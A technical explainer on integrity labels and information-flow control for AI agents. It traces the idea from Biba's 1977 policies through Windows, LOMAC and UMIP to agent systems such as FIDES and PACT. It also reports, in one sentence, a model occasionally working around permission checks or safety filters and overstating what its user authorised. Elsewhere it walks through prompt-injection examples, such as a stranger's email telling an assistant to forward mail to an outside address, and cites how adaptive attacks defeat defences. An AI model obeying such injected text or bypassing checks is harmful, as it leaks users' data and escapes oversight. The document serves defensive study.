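# Integrity levels for AI agent processes and the cost of splitting privileges

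## Why an agent's privileges should depend on what it has read

An integrity level is a rank that a computer system assigns to data or a running program to record how far it can be trusted to be free of an attacker's influence. The idea comes from work on military computers in the 1970s, and Windows now assigns such levels to ordinary programs. In the last few years, security researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are programs that let a language model use software tools to do things like query a database, send an email or move money. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and that text can steer them. The researchers therefore propose making an agent's privileges depend on what it has read. For example, an agent that has read only its user's words may send an email, but it loses that privilege for the rest of the run once it reads a stranger's web page.

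### The agent loop and a hostile email

Most agents work in the loop that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A program sends the model a conversation containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model either requests a tool call with particular arguments or writes a reply for the user, which ends the run. If the model requests a call, the program makes it, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Whatever a tool returns therefore stays in view and, if malicious, can influence every later decision. However, the program that makes the calls is ordinary code and can refuse any of them.

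For example, an assistant might have three tools, named as in the same paper: `read_emails`, `send_message` (used here to send email) and `set_event`, which creates calendar events. Its user asks it to summarize the week's emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. Ten emails match. Nine are from colleagues, but the tenth is from a stranger and tells the assistant to drop its task and forward the newest email in the mailbox to an outside address.

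The model requests `read_emails`, and the program fetches all ten and appends them to the model's context. The model now chooses its next step with the stranger's sentence in that context. If it requests a `send_message` to the outside address, the program sends the email, because nothing in the loop distinguishes that request from the one the user wanted. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in data the agent reads, as if its user had given them.

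*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. An email assistant meets all three as soon as it is installed, since anyone can send it mail. The trifecta describes data theft, but a stranger could also email the assistant instructions to create a false calendar event. That attack requires a tool that can change the calendar, but no access to private data or means of sending data out.

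### Why the model cannot do the sorting itself

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by fixing the command's structure before the user's text arrives, so the database never parses that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this fix does not carry over to prompt injection because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates code from data. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model has no internal distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token.

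System, user and tool messages reach the model as one continuous sequence. Developers mark each part, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that only these special markers tell the parts apart, with no separation in the architecture. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well the markers work. They wrapped identical text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to detect, from the model's internal activations, which marker was in force. When they marked user-style text as tool output, the classifiers still gave it a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text across four open models. In another 1,000 trials, with a command hidden in a web page, the agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time where the command registered least as user text and 70 per cent where it registered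 most. The models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

Newer commercial models resist prompt injection better. *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, in The Decoder, gives Anthropic's figures, which show no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after fifteen attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 did better on an external benchmark of such attacks than any of the company's previous models.

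This is real progress, and it weakens any argument that an agent is bound to obey the next hostile email. But a low attack success rate is not a guarantee, because it covers only the attacks that were tried. Narisetty and colleagues cite twelve published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success. Once attackers tailored their attacks to each defence, most of the twelve failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

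A check in ordinary code, outside the model, does not depend on the model's judgement. There is still little evidence that such checks hold up against a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which compares each tool call with a set of privilege rules. On a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written with the defence in mind did no better, at 2.6 per cent. They used a single attack template and call the result one small data point.

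### Labels and the join

To decide whether to refuse a tool call, code can check a label, which is a mark attached to data or to a process. The label records an integrity level and, in some systems, who may read the data. Integrity concerns who may have influenced a piece of information, while confidentiality concerns who may see it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) used a database of interstate transport routes to show why one rank cannot serve for both. Many kinds of harmless programs should be able to read the routes, but hardly anyone should be able to change them because military logistics depend on them in an emergency.

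Costa and colleagues start with two integrity levels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and an order between them, T ⊑ U. The sign means that information may flow from left to right. Trusted text may go into an untrusted document; untrusted text may not go into a trusted one. The join, written ⊔, gives the label of anything derived from several sources, and it is the lowest label in the order that sits at or above all of theirs:

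- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

A mixture is no more trusted than its least trusted ingredient. If the nine colleagues' emails are labelled T and the stranger's is labelled U, a summary of all ten is labelled U, however little of the stranger's email ends up in it. Costa and colleagues take this cautious approach because tracking individual values through a language model remains an open problem, as *Kairos* (2026) notes. They give each model reply the join of the labels on everything in its prompt.

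Confidentiality works the same way, with L for public and H for secret. Pairing the two kinds of level gives four labels. The user's request might be (T, L), her calendar (T, H) and a public newsletter (U, L). The calendar is more secret than the newsletter and the newsletter is less trustworthy than the calendar, so neither label ranks above the other, which is why the order is called "partial". An answer that draws on both the calendar and the newsletter gets their join, (U, H), the most restricted of the four labels. The security literature usually calls an order in which any two labels have a join a lattice. A finer label can list everyone who may have written to a document, in which case the join is the union of the lists, or everyone who may read it, in which case the join is the intersection.

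MITRE and *Kairos* put trusted data at the top of the order and combine levels by taking the minimum, while Costa and colleagues put it at the bottom and take the join. Both conventions give the same results, and "high integrity" means trusted in both.

The mailbox assistant may take a consequential action only if the labels on the choice of tool and on every argument join to T. A consequential action is a tool call whose effects matter enough to require a trusted origin. A reference monitor enforces this rule. MITRE required that a reference monitor check every access, be impossible to tamper with, and be possible to prove correct.

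### Biba's strict rules and the low-water mark

The MITRE report was the work of Kenneth Biba, for a US Air Force project to build a secure version of the Multics operating system. Biba divided a computer into subjects, which act, and objects, which hold information. Write i(x) for the integrity level of x, with larger values for more trusted things, as Biba did. His strict policy has two main rules:

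- No reading down: a subject s may read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).
- No writing up: s may modify o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

A further rule stops a subject from invoking a more trusted one. The read and write rules prevent information from reaching a more trusted object than the one it came from. Suppose information travels through a chain of subjects, each of which reads from one object and writes to the next. Each subject is no more trusted than the object it read, and the object it writes to is no more trusted than the subject, so the last object cannot be more trusted than the first. Without the ban on reading less trusted objects, a trusted program could copy poisoned data from an untrusted file into a trusted one.

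The low-water-mark policy, in the same report, lets a subject read anything, but reading can lower the subject's level. After a subject s reads an object o, the level of s becomes min(i(s), i(o)), and it never rises again. The policy still bans writing up. When a subject writes, its level is no higher than that of anything it has read, so the same conclusion follows.

Suppose that only a trusted run of the mailbox assistant may use `send_message` and `set_event`. Under the strict rules, a run that starts as trusted can read the nine colleagues' emails but not the tenth. A run that starts as untrusted can read all ten and show the user a summary on her screen, but it cannot send messages or book events. Under the low-water mark, the run starts as trusted and drops to untrusted after reading the mailbox. The monitor then blocks it from sending its summary, even if the summary is sound.

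The scheme therefore blocks both the stranger's request and the manager's. Its strength is that it blocks them whether or not the model fell for the trick, and it would have done the same if the tenth email had been a harmless newsletter. The order of requests also matters. If the user had asked for a lunch appointment before the summary, the appointment would have gone through.

MITRE acknowledged that the low-water mark has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, because a subject that reads one object can lose access to others it needs for its work, and the only way to recover is to restart it. The strict policy makes recovery easy because it refuses the forbidden read, but it permanently prevents subjects from reading many objects.

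The report also describes a laxer "ring" policy, under which levels stay fixed and each subject may read anything but is responsible for validating it. An ordinary agent with a fixed set of tools and no labels is in much the same position. Biba required someone to verify the program's own checks before relying on this arrangement, and nobody knows how to do that for a language model.

The low-water mark is already in use for agents. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies it to an agent's stored memory, where anything derived from several entries inherits the lowest authority among them. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a run whose integrity has fallen to that of an outside website gets an error when it tries to write to a location that requires the user's integrity. David C relays a plain-language version from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes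 text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's.

### Endorsement is not declassification

A system in which trust can only fall soon becomes useless, so designers add ways to raise it again. Endorsement means deliberately raising the integrity label of data. Declassification strictly means relaxing a confidentiality label so that more people may read the data, but people often use "declassify" for both.

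When the user lets a summary of private project mail go to an outside client, she declassifies the summary, and a mistake leaks a secret. When the program pulls a date out of the stranger's email and treats it as trustworthy enough for `set_event`, it endorses the date. A bad endorsement lets a stranger influence the tools. *Agent libOS* (2026) keeps the two checks completely separate, so permission to release sensitive data can never raise that data's integrity.

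They do meet when a run can decide what to declassify, because a stranger who influences that run then controls the decision. Costa and colleagues' rule for consequential actions prevents this if it covers the tools that send data out, since only a trusted run can then release anything. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires a related property, non-malleability, which means that an attacker who controls only low-integrity data must not be able to trigger a downgrade.

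The question of how often systems unsafely "declassify" the output of a low-integrity run is therefore mostly about endorsement. The worry is usually that a privileged run will act on the output, rather than that too many people will read it.

### What a trusted label does not promise

Biba took his sense of "integrity" from ordinary speech, in which a person of integrity keeps to a standard, whether or not the standard is good. In the same way, he wrote, "integrity does not imply guarantees concerning the absolute behavior of systems". For example, a trusted label on a colleague's email records that no outsider contributed to it, but the colleague may still have the date wrong.

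Untrusted text may be true. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email requesting a travel refund, with a claim that the department head has approved it. If the claim is false, an agent that acts on it has been deceived, but if it is true, an agent that shuts out outside content ignores a legitimate approval. They take this as a reason to doubt that separating data from instructions is the right goal. Their example does at least show a limit of labels, which record where a claim came from but not whether it is true.

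An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama 3.3 70B emails that made no false claim of authority, and the user's instruction allowed the model only to read them. The model still replied in 49.8 per cent of cases, and a version specially trained against prompt injection replied in 85.1 per cent. The sender in their published example is a contracts department; if a company had listed that address as trusted, integrity labels would have let the replies through. Stronger models still go wrong, though far less often. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks or safety filters while trying to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

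All of this also depends on the initial labels being correct. Most schemes treat the user's own words as trusted, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that when a user pastes in a stranger's text, that text gets the user's label. They add that the deployed form of FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, treats unlabeled data as trusted.

### Three designs for the mailbox assistant

There are three ways to design a working mailbox assistant under Biba's rules. The first lets the assistant read any email but lowers its integrity level as it reads less trusted material, so it can no longer send email or make bookings after reading a stranger's message. The second sets a minimum integrity level before the run starts and withholds everything below it. The assistant keeps its tools but can't read email from strangers, even when the stranger is a new client with a real question.

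The last option is to split the run in two. A privileged part chooses the tool calls and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the emails and writes the summary. This comes closest to what the user asked for, but the summary still has to get from the quarantined model to the manager, and any part of it that affects what the privileged part does next needs an endorsement.

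## How operating systems have labelled processes by integrity

Two of the designs for the mailbox assistant have already been tried in ordinary operating systems. Around 2000, a Linux extension named LOMAC lowered a program's integrity level whenever it read something less trusted. A few years later, Windows Vista shipped with a web browser split into a low-integrity part that displayed pages and a medium-integrity part that did jobs such as saving files. Both systems had to run existing software that wasn't written for integrity levels, so their engineers soon found out what the designs broke.

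### Levels and labels in Windows

Permissions on most computers depend on who the user is. If she may edit a file, so may every program she runs, including one she downloaded five minutes ago. Microsoft added Mandatory Integrity Control to Vista to tell those programs apart. According to Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?*, the aim was to restrict the less trustworthy programs running under a user's account. Windows has five levels, with gaps between the numbers so that Microsoft can add more:

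| Level | Value | What usually runs there |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | 0x0000 | Processes with an anonymous identity |
| Low | 0x1000 | The part of a browser that displays web pages |
| Medium | 0x2000 | Ordinary programs |
| High | 0x3000 | Programs with administrator rights |
| System | 0x4000 | Windows services |

Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* explains how a process gets its integrity level. When a user logs on, Windows creates an access token that records her identity, groups, privileges and integrity level. The level is medium for an ordinary user. Each program she starts normally inherits the token and its level, but a program can start another one at a lower level.

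A program file can have a label too. If a medium-integrity command prompt starts a calculator whose file has a low label, the calculator runs at low integrity. In Biba's notation, the level of the new process is min(i(parent), i(program file)). This is the low-water-mark formula, but Windows applies it only to the program file at launch, not to data the program opens later.

Windows stores the label of a file or other object in a part of its security record that the system controls, separate from the permissions that users can edit. Most files have no label, and Windows treats them as medium integrity. It puts an explicit low label on anything a low-integrity process creates, because otherwise the process could not reopen its own temporary file to write to it.

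When a process asks to open an object, the Windows reference monitor compares their integrity levels before it checks the ordinary permissions. The default rule is no writing up, so a process cannot modify an object with a higher level than its own. For example, a low-integrity program running under a user's account cannot change her tax return, even though the file's permissions give her full control. Windows has no setting that turns the level check off.

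A low-integrity program can still read a user's tax return. Windows has an optional rule that stops processes from reading data at a higher integrity level, but uses it mainly to protect the memory of higher-integrity processes, which might contain passwords.

### The half of Biba that Windows left out

Windows enforces Biba's ban on writing to objects of higher integrity, but not his ban on reading objects of lower integrity. It also lacks the alternative to the read ban, a low-water mark, which would lower a process's integrity level when it reads lower-integrity data. A medium-integrity process that opens a low-integrity file therefore stays at medium.

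Untrusted data can therefore end up in trusted files. Suppose the browser saves a stranger's document with a low label. The user opens it in a medium-integrity word processor and saves a copy among her own documents. The copy has no explicit label, so Windows treats it as medium, although no one has checked the stranger's text. Copying and pasting can do the same with less effort, because processes at every level share the clipboard.

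A program with permission to change an object's owner can also deliberately raise the object's label to any level up to the program's own. Raising it further requires a privilege that Windows gives to nobody by default. Much of the software on the machine can therefore endorse objects up to medium.

The remaining rules are close to Biba's ring policy. Microsoft acknowledges that its design assumes programs handling untrusted data either run at a low level or verify the data first, and that Windows does not enforce this.

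Microsoft had considered the low-water mark and rejected it because of open handles, the connections a process keeps to files and other objects it is using. A high-integrity process might hold handles to many protected objects and then drop to low integrity after opening one low-integrity file. Closing all the handles would probably make the program misbehave, but leaving them open would let other low-integrity processes tamper with the lowered process and reach the protected objects through it.

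### A low-integrity browser and its broker

Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* describes Protected Mode, which ran Internet Explorer on the assumption that an attacker already controlled the process displaying the page. When the user clicked a link, a medium-integrity process called a broker checked the address against the user's security settings, then started a low-integrity process to fetch and display the page. Browser extensions also ran in the low-integrity process, so an attacker who exploited one gained only low integrity.

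The low process cannot save a file among the user's documents or change the browser's settings. It has to send a request to the broker, which handles the Save As dialog and changes to settings. For some riskier operations, the broker also prompts the user to confirm. Microsoft had to restructure the browser to make this work.

If the address belongs to a trusted site, the broker starts a separate medium-integrity browser process for it. This is the closest Windows comes to setting a process's integrity level by what the process will read. The broker chooses the level from the address before the page arrives, so a trusted site still gets a medium-integrity process when its page includes a stranger's comment.

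Protected Mode restricts writing far more than reading. The low-integrity process can read the user's files and connect to the network, so it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Microsoft allowed this because complete isolation would have prevented everyday tasks such as uploading pictures.

Google built the Windows version of Chrome's sandbox on a similar plan. The main browser process is the broker, and it displays pages in separate processes that have very few rights. When one of these processes needs something outside its rights, it sends a request to the broker, which carries it out if a policy permits. Adobe Reader and Microsoft Office later began opening untrusted documents in low-integrity processes.

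In all these programs, the broker takes requests from a process that an attacker may control, so it must treat each request as hostile. A flaw in its checks can give the attacker the broker's higher rights.

### LOMAC lowers programs as they read

LOMAC took the approach that Microsoft later rejected. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes the system as an attempt to bring mandatory integrity protection to standard Linux without making users configure anything or change their habits. It had two levels, high for the system's programs, libraries and configuration files, and low for users' files, downloads and the network. A list of 25 rules assigned each file a level based on its location, and that level never changed.

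In LOMAC, a process started at its parent's level and dropped to low as soon as it read a low file or received anything from the network. A low process could not modify high files or send signals to high processes, even if it ran as root, the Linux administrator account. Fraser pointed out that LOMAC could not detect whether low-integrity data had compromised a program that read it, so it lowered the program either way.

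This assigned most programs a level without any configuration. A user's command shell started at high integrity and dropped to low when it read her personal settings file, which was labelled low. Every program she then ran from that shell also started low. The administrator's home directory was labelled high, so the administrator's shell stayed high.

There is little evidence on how usable people found LOMAC. Fraser had an anecdote but no formal usability study. In January 2001 he reinstalled LOMAC on his chief scientist's workstation and forgot to mention it. The scientist did not notice for eleven days, though he had not used the machine much.

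Temporary files always had the low integrity level, so programs that depend on them, including the text editor Emacs and the compiler gcc, could not run at the high level. Fraser dropped an earlier version with three levels, which protected more of the user's own files but forced people to open separate text editors for files at different levels.

LOMAC slowed the compilation of a Linux kernel by 3.1 per cent and cut the rate of program launches by 16.4 per cent, before Fraser had tried to optimise it. LOMAC did not check every access, as a reference monitor must. A program could bypass its checks by mapping a file into memory and changing the file there, since such changes need no further request to the kernel. FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, later had its own LOMAC module, and its manual page, *mac lomac.4*, lists settings for revoking these memory maps.

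### Self-revocation

The low-water mark caused trouble even with no attacker present. In *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)*, a message to a security mailing list, Fraser (2000) recalled typing a routine command, `ps auxw | less`, while working at the high level. The `ps` program lists the running processes, and a temporary channel called a pipe carries the list to `less`, which displays it. With an early LOMAC prototype, the command went like this:

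1. Both programs and the pipe start at high.
2. `ps` reads some low-integrity system information and drops to low.
3. `ps` tries to write its list to the pipe, which is still high, and LOMAC refuses.
4. `less` receives nothing and shows an empty screen.

This is self-revocation, in which what a process has just read causes it to lose access to something it was already using. LOMAC was applying Biba's rule correctly, but the user thinks of the two programs as one job.

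Fraser's remedy was to have LOMAC lower every process in a job together and stop assigning levels to the pipes between them. LOMAC then needed a rule to prevent other jobs from smuggling data through those pipes. UC Riverside's course slides, *Integrity* (2025), reproduce a page of Fraser's original paper that explains why this was difficult. Allowing only one job to hold a given pipe would have broken the C shell, a common command interpreter, because it creates the pipe itself before passing it to the job. Fraser instead let the first job to read from or write to a pipe own it permanently, but some scheduled tasks still used pipes in ways that caused problems.

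Open files raise the same problem. Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014), in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, note that most programs can handle a failure to open a file, but few are written to handle losing access to a file they have already opened. A program that loses access this way may crash or leave its output half written.

An agent could fail in much the same way. If the mailbox assistant has created three of five calendar events when it opens a stranger's email, the low-water mark will stop it from creating the other two.

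Sze and colleagues' system tracks what each process is using and refuses to open a low-integrity file if lowering the process would cut off something it needs. The system follows the actual flow of information between processes. According to *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, this lets it handle network-style connections that LOMAC's job rule could not. The program still can't read the file, but the error occurs when it tries to open the file, where the program's author probably planned for one.

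### Programs that LOMAC never lowered

Some programs have to do what the low-water mark forbids. On the Linux systems of the time, `pump` set up the network connection by changing system settings, following instructions from a remote server. The logging program, `syslogd`, copied messages from low-integrity programs into a protected log. Fraser put both on a short list of trusted programs whose integrity level LOMAC never lowered.

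He added `sshd`, the remote login server, because administrators could otherwise have changed the system only from the machine itself. He also supplied `lup`, an endorsement tool that copied low-integrity files, such as downloaded updates, into the protected area. It relied on an administrator to check the files first.

The exemption only kept a program's integrity level from being lowered, so an attacker gained nothing by running `lup` from a low-integrity shell. But if an attacker took over `sshd` while it was running at high integrity, LOMAC would not prevent any of the damage.

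### UMIP narrows the exceptions

Six years later, Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, tried to make such exceptions smaller. Their system, UMIP, also ran on Linux and had two levels, and a process dropped to the lower one when it received network traffic or read a contaminated file. They wanted few exceptions, each easy to specify and of as little use to an attacker as possible, and they settled on two types.

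One type of exemption lets a program keep its high integrity level after contact with low-integrity data, with separate exemptions for network traffic, messages from other programs on the machine, and files. Under UMIP, `sshd` has only the network exemption, so its level still drops if it reads a low-integrity file, whereas under LOMAC it never dropped.

The other type lets a program drop in integrity as usual but keep a few named permissions. An FTP server, which transfers files over the network, can keep permission to read the protected password file to check logins and to write to its own log. If an attacker uses a flaw in the server to start a command shell, the shell gets neither permission. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who injects code into the server itself can still read the password file.

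UMIP also needed hardly any labelling. If a file's existing permissions did not let everyone write to it, UMIP protected it from low-integrity processes. It separately marked files that a low-integrity process had written to under an exception. Both the protection and the mark are useful for a system log, for example. Network programs write to the log, so its contents deserve little trust, but an intruder must not be able to erase it. If each file had only one integrity level, the log would have to be either trusted or unprotected.

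Li and colleagues ran UMIP for a few months on their research group's server. Its policy named 17 programs. Four could keep their high level: `sshd`, the automatic updater and two programs for viewing or editing files. The other 13, including the web, mail and printing servers, got special permissions while running at the low level. This policy was very small compared with a typical one for SELinux, a more elaborate Linux security system, which has thousands of rules. But a single server is a narrow test, and the researchers did not examine the 17 programs to see whether they deserved the trust.

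In a security test, a simulated attacker had a remote shell with root privileges. With UMIP running, the attacker could not install either of two rootkits, which are tools for keeping hidden control of a machine. The attacker also failed to email out the password file or alter a user's web pages. None of these attacks went through the 17 programs with exceptions, but an attacker who knew the policy would start with those programs.

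UMIP lowered the overall score on one standard set of speed tests by 3 per cent. Individual reads and writes slowed more, by 18 and 16 per cent. Li and colleagues did not report how often UMIP refused something a user legitimately wanted to do, so their work is better evidence of the number of exceptions than of the inconvenience that remained.

### The cost of lowering everything at once

Windows never lowered a program's integrity level as it read data, but Vista did lower the level of nearly every program that a home user ran. Fathi, who ran core operating system development at Microsoft, reports in *User Account Control* that about 75 per cent of machines, excluding those in companies and in families using parental controls, had a single account with full administrator rights. Much of the software for these machines was written on the assumption that it could change anything.

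User Account Control gave each administrator two tokens at logon. Almost all her programs ran with the first, which had medium integrity and lacked administrator privileges. The second had high integrity and full rights. When a program needed those rights, Windows prompted her for approval and, if she gave it, ran the program with the second token. People without administrator accounts got only a medium-integrity token and had to supply an administrator's password to run such a program.

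In Vista's first several months, 775,312 different applications and tasks produced these prompts. By August 2008 the number had fallen 78 per cent, to 168,149. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell less, from 50 to 33 per cent. A session runs from logon to logoff, up to a maximum of 24 hours. Windows itself produced about 40 per cent of all prompts, so outside developers could remove only some of them.

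Fathi credits much of the improvement to developers who rewrote their software, though he adds that people install less and change fewer settings as a machine gets older. The data came from customers who had agreed to share it, and it counts requests for administrator rights. Users approved about nine in ten of these requests, and the program usually worked once they did, so the figures measure interruptions better than lost work.

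The burden could fall this far because most of the programs had never really needed administrator rights. But the mailbox assistant has to both read strangers' email and send messages, and no rewrite can remove either need.

### What Windows offers AI agents

Microsoft has begun to build separate protections for agents. In late 2025 it started previewing an agent workspace, a Windows session in which an agent works under its own account while the user keeps working under hers. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that developers use to confine agents and the code that agents write.

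MXC offers several degrees of confinement. Process isolation restricts a process to chosen files and network locations, and GitHub's command-line coding agent already uses it for the code it generates. Session isolation puts the agent in a separate session with its own user account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. Windows records everything the agent does under that account, so an administrator can tell the agent's actions from the user's.

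The developer sets the limits in a configuration file, which specifies the folders the agent may read or change, the network access it has, and whether it may use features such as the clipboard. In the notes published with the code, Microsoft warns that some of the policies MXC generates are too permissive and that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet.

In *MXC Internals*, Holmwood (2026) examines the source code to see how Windows applies these settings. In the most common form of process isolation, MXC creates the process suspended and attaches the restrictions before letting it run. A newer form passes the whole specification to Windows in one call. The specification includes an integrity level, so Mandatory Integrity Control remains as one of many launch settings.

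For session isolation, MXC has Windows create a new account for the agent, shares selected folders with it, runs the program, and deletes the account afterwards. Sharing a folder shares everything inside it, so MXC currently drops any request to share a whole drive or the main Windows folder, which would give the agent far too much access.

The agent's rights come from its account and from settings fixed at launch. Nothing in Microsoft's announcement, its notes or Holmwood's account of the code describes a privilege that changes with the data an agent has read. Microsoft's Defender security software looks for prompt injection in content, but it does not track integrity.

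The mailbox assistant would therefore have the same folder and network access after opening the stranger's email as before. A developer could run the part that reads email in a more restricted container, but would have to decide that in advance. MXC's settings also cover only files, connections and the screen, whereas the danger is that the assistant sends an ordinary email to the wrong person. Preventing that requires checking each of the agent's tool calls against a record of what it has read.

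## Lowering an agent's level as it reads

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps such a record. It applies LOMAC's rule to a conversation instead of a process, lowering the label when a tool returns less trusted data. Security researchers call this kind of record-keeping taint tracking, because a label spreads from a piece of data to whatever the program makes from it.

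### The loop with labels

FIDES makes three additions to the ordinary agent loop. Each tool labels the data it returns. The program that runs the loop keeps one label for the whole conversation, the join of the labels on all its messages. Before each tool call, a policy check compares the call's labels with what that tool requires. For integrity alone, the simplest version of the loop comes to this:

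```
context = developer's instructions + user's request
label   = T

repeat:
    output = model(context)              # the output gets `label`
    if output is a reply to the user:
        show it and stop
    if policy(output, label) refuses:    # the output is a tool call
        add "call blocked" to context
        continue
    result = run the tool
    result_label = label ⊔ labels of all data the tool read
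    put result_label on everything the tool changed
    add result to context
    label = label ⊔ result_label
```

In the formal version, a refused call ends the run. For their tests, Costa and colleagues had the program report the refusal to the model, which could then try something else.

The mailbox assistant's run goes as follows:

1. The context holds the developer's instructions and the user's request, and its label is T.
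2. The model requests `read_emails`. The request gets the label T, and the program makes the call.
3. Ten emails come back, nine with the label T and the stranger's with U, so the context drops to U.
4. The model writes a summary and requests `send_message` with the manager's address. The choice of tool, the address and the summary all come from a model that has read the stranger's email, so all three get U.
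5. The policy for `send_message` requires T, so the program refuses.
6. The model shows the user its summary on screen, because FIDES does not count replies to the user as consequential.

### Why an output inherits every label

The label U looks wrong for the manager's address, which came from the user. In ordinary code, a tracker could trace the address back to the user, because a line such as `c = a + b` shows that c depends only on a and b. A language model has no such lines to inspect, since it computes each word of its output from all the text before it.

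Checking where the words came from is not enough either. Suppose the stranger's email says that the manager is on leave and that a colleague, whose address appears in one of the trusted emails, is collecting the updates. The model might then send the summary to that colleague. The stranger would have chosen the recipient, even though the address came from a trusted email. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the same point about tools. A name such as `repo.write_file` may come from a trusted list even though an attacker's text caused the model to pick it, so the paper's system tracks what influenced a choice as well as where its characters came from.

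### Label creep

After step 3, the assistant cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the conversation, even for a new request that has nothing to do with the stranger's email. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this label creep, an older security term.

The model can cause creep unnecessarily. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user had named a Slack channel, but the model listed all the channels, and reading the list lowered its integrity level. Creep also carries over to later runs, because the program labels whatever a tool changes. If an untrusted run is allowed to save a note, the program labels the note U, and any later run that reads the note becomes U too.

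Confidentiality labels also become more restrictive as an agent reads. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent is answering Alex's mail. Priya has sent Alex sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see them, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only people permitted to read both may read what it writes: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. This keeps the figures from Marco, which is the purpose of the example. The same rule would also stop the agent from thanking Priya for her email without Alex's approval.

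### Labelling fields and arguments separately

One remedy is to label each field of a tool's result separately, as FIDES can. Mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address, for example, so the address might get T while the subject and body get U. But this helps only if the untrusted fields stay out of the context. In the loop above, the whole email enters the context, so the join is U even if the address is labelled T. The full FIDES design therefore keeps untrusted fields in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading.

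Somebody also has to label the individual fields in a tool's result. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that can track each field separately, but a field without its own label inherits the label of the whole result. If the developer who connects the tool sets no field labels, tracking the fields separately has no benefit.

Enforcing integrity on individual tool arguments is more promising. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. A monitor that allows or blocks the whole call based on whether any argument is untrusted must either block this task or allow an attack in which the page also picks the recipient.

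The PACT system gives each argument of a call a role. Recipients, web addresses and file paths are targets, which need a trusted origin, while message bodies and summaries are content, which may come from anywhere. Commands, credentials, settings and the selection of objects have separate roles. In tests where the researchers supplied the true origin of every value, giving each call a single verdict let 8.3 per cent of legitimate tasks through. Applying one trust threshold to all of a call's arguments raised that to 58.3 per cent, and using separate roles raised it to 100 per cent. All three methods blocked every attack.

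Costa and colleagues' policies can make the same distinction, requiring a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. Their system, FIDES, can establish where the recipient came from because the untrusted text was passed in a variable that the planner had not read. PACT instead lets the model read the page and works out each argument's origin afterwards, by matching text, applying rules of thumb and asking a language model about unclear cases. On 20 real tools, it identified an argument's origin correctly 77.4 per cent of the time and its role 87.1 per cent.

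The system also has to keep track of origins from one step to the next. When Fan and colleagues switched off that part of PACT in a controlled test, security fell from 100 to 80 per cent, because untrusted text could lose its mark when it passed through an intermediate tool. Text matching alone would not catch the stranger who redirects the summary to a colleague, since the address comes from a trusted email. Fan and colleagues' guarantee also excludes attacks that make the model pick a dangerous tool with trusted arguments and attacks that put harmful text in a permitted message body.

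### Estimating which inputs mattered

Siddiqui and colleagues instead try to drop the labels of documents that made no difference to the answer. With two integrity levels, their method works like this:

1. The model answers from all the documents, producing an answer y.
2. The program removes the untrusted documents and measures how likely the model is to write y without them. The measure is perplexity, which is higher the more a text surprises the model.
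3. If perplexity rises by no more than a set tolerance λ, the model answers again from the trusted documents alone. The program discards y and returns the new answer with the label T.
4. If perplexity rises by more than λ, the answer keeps the label U.

The estimate in step 2 can be wrong, and an attacker can manipulate it. The label is still correct, because the model wrote the new answer without the untrusted documents in its context. A bad estimate can lower the new answer's quality, since the answer may lack information that only an untrusted document contained. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the upgrade.

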